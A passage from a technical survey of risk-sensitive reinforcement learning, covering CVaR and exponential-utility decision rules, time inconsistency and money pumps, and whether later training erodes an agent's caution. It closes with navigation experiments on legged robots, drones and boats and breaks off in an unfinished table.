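Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the error. The method calculates a policy's value by letting the adversary redistribute probability one step at a time. In their example, the starting level is 0.5, and a random move leads with equal probability to a state with a choice or a state without one. In the state with a choice, the policy takes action 1 if the level is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise. The agent arrives there at level 0.5 and takes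 action 2, and the runs that reach this state are the worst half of all runs. To put all its weight on them, the adversary would have to raise the level to 1, but at that level the policy would take action 1. The calculation therefore leaves out the true worst case and overestimates the policy's CVaR. They prove that this kind of calculation can overestimate the CVaR but never underestimate it.

Godbout and Durand then prove that no algorithm can produce a universal policy, one that is optimal for every starting risk level. In the same task, with a third action available, the best action is 2 for a starting level of 0.25, 3 for 0.5 and 1 for 0.75. All three cases lead to the same state at the same current level, 0.5. A policy that depends only on the state and current level must treat them identically, so it cannot take the best action in each. Godbout and Durand recommend training separate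 policies for particular risk levels.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, nevertheless claim to find solutions for all risk levels in one training run. The two results are compatible because they track the reward threshold b rather than the risk level α. Once b is fixed, minimising the shortfall does not involve α. The level matters only for choosing the starting threshold, so one table of actions, indexed by state and threshold, can be used for every level.

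Their paper also removes a practical obstacle. In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, the agent gets no learning signal until the task ends. It also requires the value function to have a special unbounded form. If a program starts from ordinary bounded values, repeated updates send every value to zero, which leaves no basis for preferring any action. Muni and colleagues instead give the agent a signal at every step,

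b₊ − (b − r)₊

The signal counts only the part of the reward r that helps close the remaining gap b. With b = 5, a reward of 3 counts as 3, but a reward of 8 counts as only 5. Updates with this signal converge from any bounded starting values, and b can stay within a fixed range. The method still has to divide that range into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a larger error.

### Other static measures

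CVaR averages only the worst fraction of outcomes, so an agent may pass up large gains that would not make those outcomes worse. Moghimi and Ku optimise a wider family, spectral risk measures, which average all the quantiles with weights that never increase from the worst outcome to the best. The family includes CVaR, mixtures of CVaR and the mean, and the cautious forms of the Wang and power distortions.

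A spectral measure is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so a single threshold is no longer enough. The algorithm uses a concave function h of the total return Z, built from many thresholds. It holds h fixed while improving the policy's average of h(Z), then recalculates h from the new return distribution. Moghimi and Ku prove convergence for finite sets of states and actions and report better results than earlier risk-sensitive methods. The formula behind h requires bounded weights, but the Wang transform's weights are unbounded.

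While h stays fixed, the agent maximises expected utility, with h as its utility function. The CVaR agent with a fixed threshold also maximises expected utility. Static distortion rules therefore become utility rules once the agent has settled on a plan.

Some researchers train a policy on the returns of complete runs instead of calculating risk at each step. The usual CVaR version learns only from the worst fraction α of runs, so at α = 0.05 it discards 95 of every 100. It weights each remaining run by the distance between its return and the tail's upper boundary. In the running example at α = 0.1, every run in the tail returns −10, which is also the boundary, so every weight is zero and the method has no signal to learn from.

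*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a signal based on individual quantiles to the CVaR signal. Unlike static CVaR, a static quantile has a recursive formula that allows learning from all the data. CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, so the extra term leaves the goal unchanged. Luo and Delage report much more efficient learning than with the CVaR signal alone. However, they consider only policies that choose actions from the current state, so those choices cannot depend on past reward unless the state records it.

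### The link to independence

The reversal in Lim and Malik's third example violates independence, an axiom about mixing gambles, which Yaari's theory drops. On its own, a certain 0.01 beats the second attempt. When each is mixed with the same 0.7 chance of a certain 1, the second attempt is better, with a CVaR of 0.55 against 0.01. The certain 1 comes from a successful first attempt, which the agent takes into account when planning but not after that attempt has failed.

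Before the task begins, the agent would therefore give up to 0.54 of its return to commit itself to the second attempt, because subtracting a fixed amount from the return lowers the CVaR by the same amount.

A money pump exploits such a reversal through a series of trades. The agent accepts each trade and ends up worse off whatever happens. Suppose the agent starts with the cautious arrangement, under which it receives 0.01 if the first attempt fails.

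1. Before the first attempt, a trader offers to replace the 0.01 with a second attempt for a fee of 0.1. This raises the CVaR from 0.01 to 0.45, so the agent accepts.
2. If the first attempt fails, the trader offers to exchange the second attempt for the original 0.01, for a further fee of 0.005. The second attempt now has a CVaR of 0, so the agent accepts again.

If the first attempt succeeds, the agent ends with 0.9 instead of 1. If it fails, the agent ends with −0.095 instead of 0.01. In both cases, it would have done better by refusing to trade.

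This works on a naive chooser, but a sophisticated one foresees the second trade and refuses to pay the first fee, which would gain it nothing. That leaves it with a CVaR of 0.01 when it could have had 0.55. It would pay up to 0.54 to have the 0.01 payment withdrawn. An extra option normally does no harm because an agent can ignore it, but this agent foresees that it will take the option. The IQN agent is in this position because its critic predicts its later caution.

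A resolute chooser accepts the first trade, refuses the second and gambles as planned. It avoids the pump and has a CVaR of 0.45 after the fee. The standard objection is that, after the failure, it takes an action that its own measure now ranks lower, only because it had planned to. The reply is that the failure doesn't change its goal, which concerns complete runs, including those in which the first attempt succeeds.

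A person may need willpower to keep to such a plan, but a program only needs to store the running threshold and use it to choose each action. It doesn't recalculate CVaR from each new state, which could lead it to depart from the plan. The designer still has to decide when a run begins. A delivery robot that restarts its threshold every morning will make different choices from one that goes a year without a reset.

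### Exponential utility

An agent with exponential utility never faces the reversal, because expected utility satisfies independence. Let λ be the coefficient of risk aversion. The certain amount that the agent values as highly as a random return Z is

V(Z) = −(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λZ)]

For the running example's gamble with λ = 0.1, the average inside the logarithm is 0.8e⁻¹ + 0.2e, or about 0.838. The gamble is therefore worth about 1.8, less than the safe option's 4.

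Without discounting, rewards already collected do not affect the agent's ranking of actions, because a past reward C contributes only a common factor:

E[e^(−λ(C+Z))] = e^(−λC) E[e^(−λZ)]

The agent therefore needs no record of past reward. The static version, which applies the formula once to the whole return, also gives the same value as the nested version, which applies it again at every step.

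In the third example, the agent prefers the second attempt to the payment unless λ exceeds about 120. This threshold is the same before the first attempt and after a failure, so no trader can profit from the agent changing its mind.

With discounting, the right coefficient depends on when the choice comes. Measured from the start of the task, a return Z that begins t steps later counts as γᵗZ, so the agent should apply the coefficient λγᵗ to it. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the coefficient falls to about 0.053 after six steps and 0.048 after seven. The running example's gamble is better than the safe 4 when the coefficient is below about 0.052, so the agent should refuse the gamble if the choice comes six or fewer steps after the start and accept it if the choice comes later.

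If the rule keeps the coefficient λ at 0.1 throughout, the agent will plan to gamble at the seventh step but refuse when it gets there, which is the same kind of inconsistency as before. To avoid this, the rule has to multiply λ by γ after every step. The continuation policy then changes over time, so the critic needs the step number as an input, but the agent still doesn't need a record of past reward.

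### Stability under reflection

Unlike a robot controller, an advanced AI system might question its own risk rule. Forethought argues that constant absolute risk aversion, the economists' name for exponential utility, should survive such questioning. An agent with this utility function satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so the usual money pumps do not work on it. If its probabilities are also coherent, it avoids Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

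Forethought also considers repeated gambles. Many cautious agents that would refuse a single favourable gamble would accept a long enough series of them, because good and bad luck tend to even out. An agent that expects many similar choices might therefore decide to act risk-neutrally in all of them. A similar argument applies to many copies of one system that each face the gamble once and care about the total. Neither argument works for an agent with exponential utility, because if it refuses each of several independent gambles, it also refuses the whole set.

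Forethought contrasts this with rank-dependent utility, the family that includes distortion rules, mainly on the ground that the latter violates the axioms. The running example shows that static CVaR also fails the repetition test. The table compares several independent gambles with the same number of safe payments of 4, using CVaR at level 0.25 and exponential utility with λ = 0.1:

| Number of choices | Always safe | CVaR of always gambling | Exponential value of always gambling |
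|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 27.1 | 17.7 |
| 30 | 120 | 122.5 | 53.0 |

With 30 choices, the CVaR agent prefers a policy of always gambling, even though it would refuse any single gamble offered alone.

Unrelated risks can have the same effect. Forethought points out that an independent background risk never changes the choices of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion. Suppose the CVaR agent also holds a ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The worst quarter of its total returns now falls entirely within the cases where the ticket pays nothing, which have probability 0.3, so the CVaR level that applies to its choice rises from 0.25 to 0.25/0.3, or 5/6. At that level the gamble is worth 5.2, and the agent takes it over the safe 4. A fixed amount of extra wealth would not have changed its choice.

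Nested CVaR is more consistent because its recursion keeps later choices in line with earlier plans. It assigns a value of −180 to 30 gambles taken one after another, so the agent refuses them. But its values depend on how the task is divided into steps. In the two-attempt task, the value is 0 if the agent learns the results one at a time and 0.55 if it learns them together. The agent would therefore give up some reward to learn them together, and an engineer could change how cautious a controller is by making it run twice as often, without changing α.

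Forethought's case for exponential utility also has a gap when future payments are discounted. Forethought defines wealth as current net worth plus the present discounted value of future payments. If the agent recalculates this value each year and keeps the same coefficient, its attitude to a distant gamble will change as the date approaches, as in the seven-step example. The agent's preferences therefore seem to be stable only if its utility function values money as of one fixed date. Forethought accepts that real systems can only approximate the ideal, but argues that revising their preferences would not remove this limitation.

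An agent that replaces an unstable distortion rule would not necessarily become risk-neutral. In the third example, the agent has reason to adopt the running threshold, which preserves its original goal. It would still protect its worst runs, but it would gamble when far behind, and over a long series of independent choices it would accept many risks that it now refuses.

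## Whether later risk-neutral training removes the caution

There is a simple argument that caution which sits in a risk rule will survive later training:

1. The agent's caution lies entirely in a fixed risk rule.
2. Later training changes only the critic's weights.
3. It changes them only to make the predicted return distributions accurate.

The agent should therefore stay as cautious as before. In the running example, an accurate critic's predicted return distribution for the risky action still includes the possible loss, so an agent that uses CVaR at level 0.25 still chooses the safe action.

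The first premise holds only if the agent applies the rule solely when acting and the rule did not influence the training data. Agents whose rule also shapes their training, such as IQN and actor-critic agents, already have some or all of their caution in their weights. In any design, the developers decide whether later training leaves the rule unchanged. An agent whose only learned part is a critic can be trained purely for accuracy, but an actor cannot, because it has to learn to choose actions that score well.

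### Prediction training with a new continuation policy

Suppose developers continue the prediction training of an IQN agent but build the critic's targets from the next action with the highest mean return. The loss still rewards only accuracy, but the predictions change because they now describe the returns of a different policy.

In the stop-or-go example, training that assumes risk-neutral behaviour makes the agent more cautious. It changes the critic's prediction for going on from a certain 4 to the gamble, so the agent now stops and collects 3.

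The opposite can also happen. In the variant where stopping pays 5 and going on usually pays 20, the new training raises the CVaR of going on from 4 to 6, so an agent that used to stop now goes on.

In both cases the agent still takes the safe action if it reaches the later choice, because nothing follows that choice and the critic's predictions for it stay the same. The rule still works, but developers can't assume that the agent's earlier decisions won't change.

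### Return training through the rule

Developers might instead treat the critic and the rule as a single network that chooses actions, and adjust the critic's weights to raise average return. The critic would then no longer be trained only to predict.

Suppose the critic has 20 outputs for each action, at quantile levels 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. CVaR at level 0.25 is the average of the five outputs whose levels are below 0.25. For the risky action, the first four outputs are −10 and the other sixteen are 10, which gives a CVaR of −6 and a mean of 6. All 20 outputs for the safe action are 4.

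The agent chooses between the actions at random, with a preference for the one with the higher CVaR. If C_r and C_s are the CVaRs of the risky and the safe action, it takes the risky action with probability

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C_r − C_s)/T))

This is a softmax choice, and the temperature T controls how random it is. The agent's average return is 6π + 4(1 − π).

To find how the average return depends on one of the risky action's five lowest outputs, we multiply three rates of change:

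- average return rises by 6 − 4 for each unit of π;
- π rises by π(1 − π)/T for each unit of C_r;
- C_r rises by 1/5 for each unit of the output.

The gradient on each of these five outputs is therefore

(6 − 4) · π(1 − π) / (5T)

The gradient on each of the safe action's five lowest outputs has the same size and the opposite sign. The other outputs have zero gradient because the rule doesn't use them. Training raises the risky action's low outputs and lowers the safe action's until both CVaRs equal −1. The table treats the outputs as separately adjustable, but in a real network they share weights, so these changes would also affect other outputs.

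| Critic's output | Before return training | When the agent is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, levels 0.025 to 0.175 | −10 | −5 |
| Risky action, level 0.225 | 10 | 15 |
| Risky action, higher levels | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR of the risky action | −6 | −1 |
| Mean of the risky action | 6 | 7.25 |
| Safe action, levels 0.025 to 0.225 | 4 | −1 |
| Safe action, higher levels | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR of the safe action | 4 | −1 |
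| Mean of the safe action | 4 | 2.75 |

(The risky action's output at level 0.225 ends up above its neighbours. If the program sorts the outputs before averaging the lowest five, the two CVaRs meet at about −1.5 instead.)

Training continues past the point where the agent is indifferent between the actions. The 6 and the 4 in the gradient are the actions' actual average returns from the environment, so the gradient keeps raising the probability of gambling however wrong the critic becomes. That probability approaches 1, and the average return approaches 6. The rule still computes CVaR at level 0.25, but the agent no longer acts cautiously.

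Training removes the caution faster when the agent tries the gamble more often. At T = 1, the agent initially gambles about once in 22,000 decisions and needs about 27,600 exact gradient steps of size 1 to reach indifference. At T = 5, it initially gambles 12% of the time and needs only about 350 steps. If the agent always takes the higher-ranked action, a tiny change in the outputs does not alter its choice, so the gradient is zero and this form of training has no effect.

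Passing gradients through a risk measure is not harmful in itself. *RAPTOR* (Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2021) does so with exponential utility, but it maximises the utility itself, and its gradients adjust a plan or a policy instead of a prediction. In its navigation test, the agent learned to go around a zone where its movements became unpredictable, while a risk-neutral agent did not. In the running example, the caution disappears because training maximises the mean while the rule computes CVaR, and only false predictions can reconcile the two.

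### What a calibration test reveals

After this training, a developer can find the damage by comparing the critic's predictions with actual returns, but not by inspecting the risk rule alone.

A single trial of the safe action at the point of indifference is enough to suggest that the critic is wrong. The critic predicts a mean of 2.75 and gives a return of −1 a probability of 0.25, but the action always returns 4. Checking the risky action's mean takes more trials. Its returns have a standard deviation of 8, so the average of 100 trials has a standard error of 0.8, and an error of 1.25 in the predicted mean could easily be mistaken for chance. The error is easier to detect in the low quantiles. The critic's output at level 0.025 is −5, which implies that about 2.5% of returns should fall below −5, but 20% do.

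A test of the agent's overall average return would not detect the problem, because the two errors cancel. At indifference the agent takes each action half the time, so its predicted average return is (7.25 + 2.75)/2 = 5, and its actual average return is (6 + 4)/2 = 5.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives a stricter standard that avoids this problem. A decision maker should be able to use the predictions to compute the expected loss of a decision rule correctly, even if the rule is not the best one for their own goals. In the example, the developer would also check the rules "always gamble" and "always play safe", and both checks would fail.

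This matters to anyone who later uses the critic with a different rule. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that anyone who maximises an expected payoff can safely treat calibrated predictions as if they were correct, and it measures miscalibration by the payoff that person loses by trusting the predictions. Suppose an engineer notices the gambling and replaces CVaR with exponential utility, using a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.1. With an accurate critic, the gamble scores 1.8 under this rule and the agent chooses the safe action. But changing the rule doesn't repair the distorted critic. With that critic, the gamble scores 4.8 and the safe action 2.5, so the agent keeps gambling.

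### Forecasts trained to produce good decisions

Researchers in decision-focused learning deliberately train forecasting models through a decision rule. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) explains that they do this because smaller prediction errors do not always lead to better decisions. They measure how much worse a decision based on the forecast turns out than one made with perfect information, and train the model to reduce this difference.

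The closest parallel to the running example comes from investment. Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, trained a neural network to forecast share returns from the previous 60 days of data. A fixed rule then chose the portfolio w that maximised

wᵀμ̂ − λwᵀΣw

Here μ̂ is the forecast returns, Σ describes how the shares vary together, and λ sets the aversion to risk. Training could change only μ̂. Lee and colleagues used US shares from 2010 to 2024 to compare ordinary training for accuracy with training through the rule.

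With accuracy training, raising λ, the setting that controls caution, led to more diversified portfolios, as intended. The average number of shares held rose from 1.4 at λ = 0.1 to 4.0 at λ = 5. With training through the rule, λ no longer affected diversification, and the portfolio held a single share at every value of λ. When Lee and colleagues capped the weight of each share, the portfolio held the smallest number of shares that the cap allowed.

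The network had come to systematically overestimate the returns of shares it selected and underestimate those of shares it left out. Both errors grew as training gave more weight to decisions. Lee and colleagues regard these biases as useful because the portfolios usually earned more for the risk they took. At λ = 5, though, the portfolios from pure decision training also fell further from their peaks than those from accuracy training (22.3% against 19.5% for one group of shares, and 27.6% against 19.4% for the other).

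Lee and colleagues trained for risk-adjusted performance, with the same λ that the rule used, so they did not test risk-neutral training. The difference is important. For a portfolio without limits on its weights, they show that the training gradient is

(1/2λ) Σ⁻¹(μ* − μ̂)

where μ* is the true average return. This gradient vanishes when the forecast is correct, so the formula alone does not explain why the biases last. The portfolio limits, the limited data and the network itself may all contribute.

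If training rewarded average return alone, the gradient would be (1/2λ) Σ⁻¹μ*, which is not zero even when the forecast is correct. For example, if λ = 1 and the choice is between cash that earns nothing and a share with a true average return of 1 and a variance of 2, a correct forecast leads the rule to invest a quarter of the money in the share. Investing more would raise the average return, so training increases the forecast until it reaches 4 and the rule puts all the money in the share. The forecast is then four times too high, although the risk penalty has not changed.

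### World models that become optimistic

A similar problem arises in model-based reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and uses that model to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step does not always correlate with good performance on the task. They called the gap between these two training goals objective mismatch.

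In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained the model and the policy for the same objective, which favours trajectories that are realistic and highly rewarded. They prove that in a random environment, the best model for this objective multiplies the true probability of each trajectory by its return and rescales the results to add up to 1, so it differs from the true model.

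For the gamble, suppose we add 15 to every return, since the method requires positive rewards. The outcomes are then 25 and 5, and the model's probability of the bad one is

(0.2 × 5) / (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5) ≈ 0.048

The true probability is 0.2. If an agent applied CVaR at level 0.25 to this model and then subtracted the added 15, it would value the gamble at about 6.2 and prefer it to the safe 4. The size of the bias depends on the added constant. If the constant were 100 instead of 15, the model's probability of a loss would be about 0.17.

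Eysenbach and colleagues saw this optimism in experiments. In a grid world where random slips moved the agent in every direction equally often, slips in the learned model led towards the goal. In a simulated running task, the model overstated the robot's chance of staying upright after tripping. This error would mislead a cautious agent, which needs to know how often tripping leads to a fall.

As a safeguard, Eysenbach and colleagues' full method trains a classifier to tell real transitions from the model's, and penalizes the policy's reward for relying on transitions that look unrealistic. If the classifier is perfect, this penalty keeps the training objective at or below the logarithm of the true average return. On the more demanding robot tasks, however, they removed the penalty from the policy's reward because it hurt performance, and kept the classifier only in the model's training.

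*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers and sorts their solutions into four families. Differentiable planning is the family most like training for return through the risk rule. It passes gradients through the planning process so that the model and the policy train for the same goal. The review also describes a method from another family, a successor to *Mismatched No More*, whose value estimates were consistently too low, so optimism is not inevitable. These studies make the distortion in the running example plausible, but none of them trained a cautious agent for average return through its risk rule.

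### Adding a prediction loss

Developers who want to train for average return can try to keep the critic's predictions accurate by also penalising errors in them. For example, they could maximise average return minus c times the quantile loss summed over all outputs of both actions.

The quantile loss pushes each wrong output back towards its true value. The push on the risky action's output at level 0.175 is c × (0.2 − 0.175) = 0.025c, and the pushes on the other nine outputs that the rule uses are at least as strong. At T = 1, return training initially pushes each output by 0.000018. A weight of c = 0.001 makes the quantile loss's push at least 0.000025, which is enough to hold the critic at the true distribution.

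Undoing a distortion takes a much larger weight on the prediction loss, c, than preventing one. At indifference, return training pushes each of the ten outputs by 0.1, or 1 in total, while the prediction loss pushes back by 1.8c in total. The agent therefore starts to become cautious again only if c exceeds about 0.56. Developers should include the prediction loss from the first step of return training, before the critic has drifted.

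These figures apply when the critic trains equally on examples of both actions. If the examples come from the agent's own decisions, the gamble appears about once in 22,000 steps, and the weight needed to keep its predictions from changing rises from less than 0.001 to about 16.

In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients of the prediction loss and the decision loss. In a budget allocation task, the two gradients usually pointed in conflicting directions, and the prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger, so it dominated when they were simply added together. This was a drawback for the researchers, who wanted better decisions, but it offers some protection to a developer who wants caution to last.

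Their method removes that protection. It scales both gradients to the same length and moves in the direction halfway between them, and one version gradually fades out the prediction gradient. This is reasonable in their setting, where accurate predictions are also ideal for decisions and the two goals conflict only during training. In the running example the conflict is permanent, because accurate predictions lead a CVaR agent to give up 2 units of average return, so nothing would stop the critic from drifting once the prediction gradient had faded.

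### Changing or bypassing the rule

Developers can also remove the caution while leaving the critic perfectly accurate. This is most likely to happen through ordinary tuning, without anyone having to decide that the agent should be less cautious. Suppose a team tries CVaR levels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the running example and keeps the one with the best average return. The average returns are 4, 4, 6 and 6, so the team will choose 0.75 or 1, and the agent gambles at both levels.

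*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze where tuning would have this effect. The shortest path to the goal passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points, so the expected loss is only 6.4 points. This path has the best average return, but the longer path has the best CVaR. A team that compared risk levels by average score would select one that sends the agent through the guarded zone.

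If the team makes the level α trainable, the caution may disappear even faster. The CVaR of the gamble is 10 − 4/α for any α above 0.2, so at α = 0.25 it rises at a rate of 64 per unit of α, compared with 0.2 per unit of a single critic output. Return training would therefore push α up much harder than it pushes the predictions. Greenberg and colleagues instead start training at α = 1 and gradually lower it to the cautious target. Some agents adjust their own risk level.

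Developers may also copy the agent's behaviour into an actor, perhaps because a single network is quicker to run. The copy is cautious at first, but its caution is now stored in its weights, where later training can change it. If the actor chooses how much to stake on the gamble, training it to maximise expected return will push the stake from nothing towards everything. A calibration test would not detect this, because the critic's predictions can remain accurate even when the actor does not use them.

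Finally, someone may drop the rule, which requires no training. In the design of Dabney and colleagues, changing one setting is enough. Moving the critic to a new program that ranks actions by their means would also drop the rule, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Losses that drop out of the data

The caution can disappear even when all three premises are true. Suppose an action pays 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 8.9, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it to a guaranteed 4. Its CVaR at level 0.05 is −12, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at that level chooses the guaranteed 4.

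Suppose the critic continues its prediction training on 100 new samples of the action, with enough quantiles to represent the tail. The table shows what it learns if it fits the samples perfectly.

| Losses among 100 samples | Probability | CVaR at level 0.05 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | risky |
| 1 | 37% | −12 | safe |
| 2 or more | 26% | −34 or lower | safe |

In more than a third of cases, the agent starts taking the risk, even though its decision rule is unchanged and the training rewarded only accuracy. The argument that caution persists therefore needs a fourth premise, that the training data continue to include the bad outcomes at roughly their true frequency. Reducing the chance of missing the loss to below 5% takes 299 samples.

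A cautious agent makes the problem worse by avoiding the action. Many agents train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience that drops its oldest entries. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, point out that once the disasters have left the buffer, the updated value function no longer discourages the agent from repeating them. Keeping all past experience does not fully solve this. As the agent keeps avoiding a dangerous state, examples of that state make up less and less of the data, and a neural network may forget what it learned from them. Even in very simple tasks, ordinary DQN agents kept returning to disastrous states for as long as they were learning.

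Lipton and colleagues permanently store the states that came shortly before each disaster in a separate danger buffer. They train a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a state will soon lead to disaster, taking half its examples from the danger buffer and half from a buffer of safe states. They then subtract λ times the predicted probability from the training target for the agent's value function. In the simple tasks, the resulting agents learned to avoid disaster indefinitely. If the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, a perfect fear model lowers average return by no more than λε.

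This penalty changes the value function, so it would make a distributional critic's predictions inaccurate. A developer who wants to keep caution in the rule could instead add stored or simulated disasters to the training data and correct for their frequency. Greenberg and colleagues use this kind of correction when they oversample dangerous conditions. For the action above, a simulator might produce the loss in 25% of samples instead of 1%. Each loss then gets a weight of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 and each win a weight of 0.99/0.75 = 1.32, which restores the true probabilities on average. The chance that 100 samples contain no loss is now negligible. The method works only if developers know which conditions lead to disaster and can produce them.

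### Fears that the agent never corrects

A lack of data can also preserve caution, including caution that was never justified. Suppose an agent tries the running example's gamble five times and then ranks the actions by their average returns so far. The gamble's average is 10 if there are no losses, and each loss lowers it by 4, so after two losses it is 2 and the agent prefers the safe 4. If the agent never explores again, it won't find out that the gamble averages 6. About 26% of such agents will lose at least twice in five tries and avoid the gamble for good, even though none of them has a risk rule.

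*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) calls this the hot stove effect and shows that it can occur without complete avoidance. In the main illustration, a learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive and only one more otherwise. The payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the learner's expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average. This happens because ten more samples dilute a lucky start much more than one more sample dilutes an unlucky start.

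Denrell proves that the downward bias occurs for any payoff distribution if a higher first average leads to more sampling. It also occurs if the learner gives extra weight to recent payoffs, as agents that learn with a fixed step size do. Ideal Bayesian learners are unbiased on average, but when payoffs are normally distributed, most still end up with estimates that are too low. The bias in simple averages fades as samples accumulate, but an agent that has almost stopped trying an action gathers them very slowly.

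The agent may therefore still avoid some worthwhile risks after an engineer replaces CVaR with the mean. Some of its apparent caution came from an unlucky sample, and changing the rule doesn't add the missing experience. Further training for average return won't add it either, unless the agent explores or the developers provide data on the actions it avoids.

When an agent avoids an action, its critic can therefore stop predicting a real danger or keep predicting one that doesn't exist. If the critic stored its predictions as separate entries in a table, the prediction for an avoided action would stay fixed. In a neural network, training on other actions can move that prediction up or down. If it drifts up, the agent eventually tries the action again and corrects the error, though it may suffer the loss that the critic had stopped predicting. If it drifts down, the agent keeps avoiding the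 action and the error remains.

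## Experiments that change the risk level after training

An engineer can test how much a risk level affects an agent's behaviour by freezing the trained network, changing the level and observing the agent. Researchers have done this with ground robots, drones and boats, mostly in simulation. In some designs the level is an input to a policy that has learned a range of behaviours, while in others it changes how the agent interprets its critic's predictions.

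### The level as an input to a trained policy

Choi and colleagues argue that most learned navigation does little to protect people from rare, serious accidents, even where protection might reduce performance only slightly. Their indoor navigation method, RC-DSAC, trains its actor and critic across many risk levels, so an operator can pick a level without retraining. It was safer than conventional deep reinforcement learning, and its sensitivity to collisions was adjustable. The risk level stayed fixed throughout a deployment, and later researchers tried to improve on this.

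Schneider and colleagues applied the same kind of control to a four-legged robot, using the Wang transform. They used the critic only to train the policy, so after training the risk level was a policy input, which the operator set along with the walking speed.

On a simulated obstacle course, the robot walked slowly at the cautious setting and got down steep stairs on every attempt, but it would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. At the bold setting, it always tried both. It usually got over the barrier, but it often crashed in the pit and fell on the stairs in most attempts.

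The researchers then told a real robot to walk up two steps of different heights:

| Setting | 27 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded | 41 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
| Bold | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

(These counts come from the paper's percentages, which fit eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one. Its text gives the two numbers the other way round.)

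No setting got the robot up the higher step, so refusing was the right decision there. On the lower step, the bold setting did best, though eight tries are too few to say by how much. The paper also labels its settings inconsistently, since positive parameter values are cautious in its formula but its hardware results list −1.5 as the cautious setting.

In simulation, average return generally rose as the setting became more cautious. Schneider and colleagues suggest that at bold settings the policy pursued high rewards through actions that often failed. They trained only one network per method for this comparison, so the trend could partly reflect the particular network they trained.

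### The level applied to a critic

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, applied the risk level to an IQN critic instead. Their method, ART-IQN, flies a palm-sized drone that detects obstacles along four laser beams but not between them. During training they sampled a new CVaR level for each flight, so the critic learned from both cautious and bold flights. The network does not receive the level as an input, so its predictions do not depend on the level in use.

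They then ran the finished network at five fixed levels, in 100 random simulated layouts for each number of obstacles. With two obstacles the level made little difference. These are the results with twelve:

| CVaR level | Success | Collisions | Out of time | Average return | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 20.4 | 18.5 s |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 21.6 | 13.2 s |
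| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 19.8 | 9.5 s |
| 0.75 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 18.3 | 8.6 s |
| 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 16.3 | 8.1 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 24.9 | 11.8 s |

Lowering the risk level from 1 to 0.1 more than halved the collisions, but the drone then ran out of time on about a quarter of its flights.

Level 1 had the lowest average return in the table, although it ranks actions by their predicted average return. This would not happen with a perfect critic of the neutral policy. The critic was imperfect, the drone saw little of its surroundings, and the training data came from flights at every level, any of which might explain the result. Whatever the cause, caution increased the average return on this task, so further training for average return might preserve that caution.

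The adaptive rule in the last row sets the CVaR level during the flight, based on how far the lower half of the predicted returns spreads below the median. In the running example, the gamble's median is 10 and two fifths of its lower half lie 20 below that, so the spread is 0.4 × 20² = 160. For the safe action it is 0. The rule lowers the CVaR level when the spread grows from one moment to the next and raises it when the spread shrinks, keeping it between 0.1 and 1. In one simulated flight, the drone started at full speed, slowed among the obstacles in the middle, and sped up again near the goal.

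The adaptive drone had the highest average return, but its success rate was 70%, compared with 67% at a fixed risk level of 0.25, which is a small difference for a test on 100 layouts. Liu and colleagues also report a better balance of speed and safety on the real drone. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a 2026 review, still presents ART-IQN as a way to make tiny drones fly fast in the open and carefully in clutter.

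### The same critic at five levels

In *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023) trained an IQN critic for a small boat at level 1, both for choosing actions and for building the training targets, and lowered the level only after training. All the caution therefore came from the rule, whereas the drone's critic had already learned from cautious flights.

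The boat had to cross a 50-metre square with obstacles and whirlpools that it could not see in advance. The researchers tried fixed risk levels and one that decreased as the boat approached the nearest obstacle, from 1 at ten metres or more towards 0 at contact.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, using their own IQN critics, also trained at level 1. The table shows both sets of results for the hardest setting, which has eight whirlpools and ten obstacles. "Other failures" are presumably almost all collisions.

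| Level | Success (Lin and colleagues) | Left the area | Other failures | Success (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
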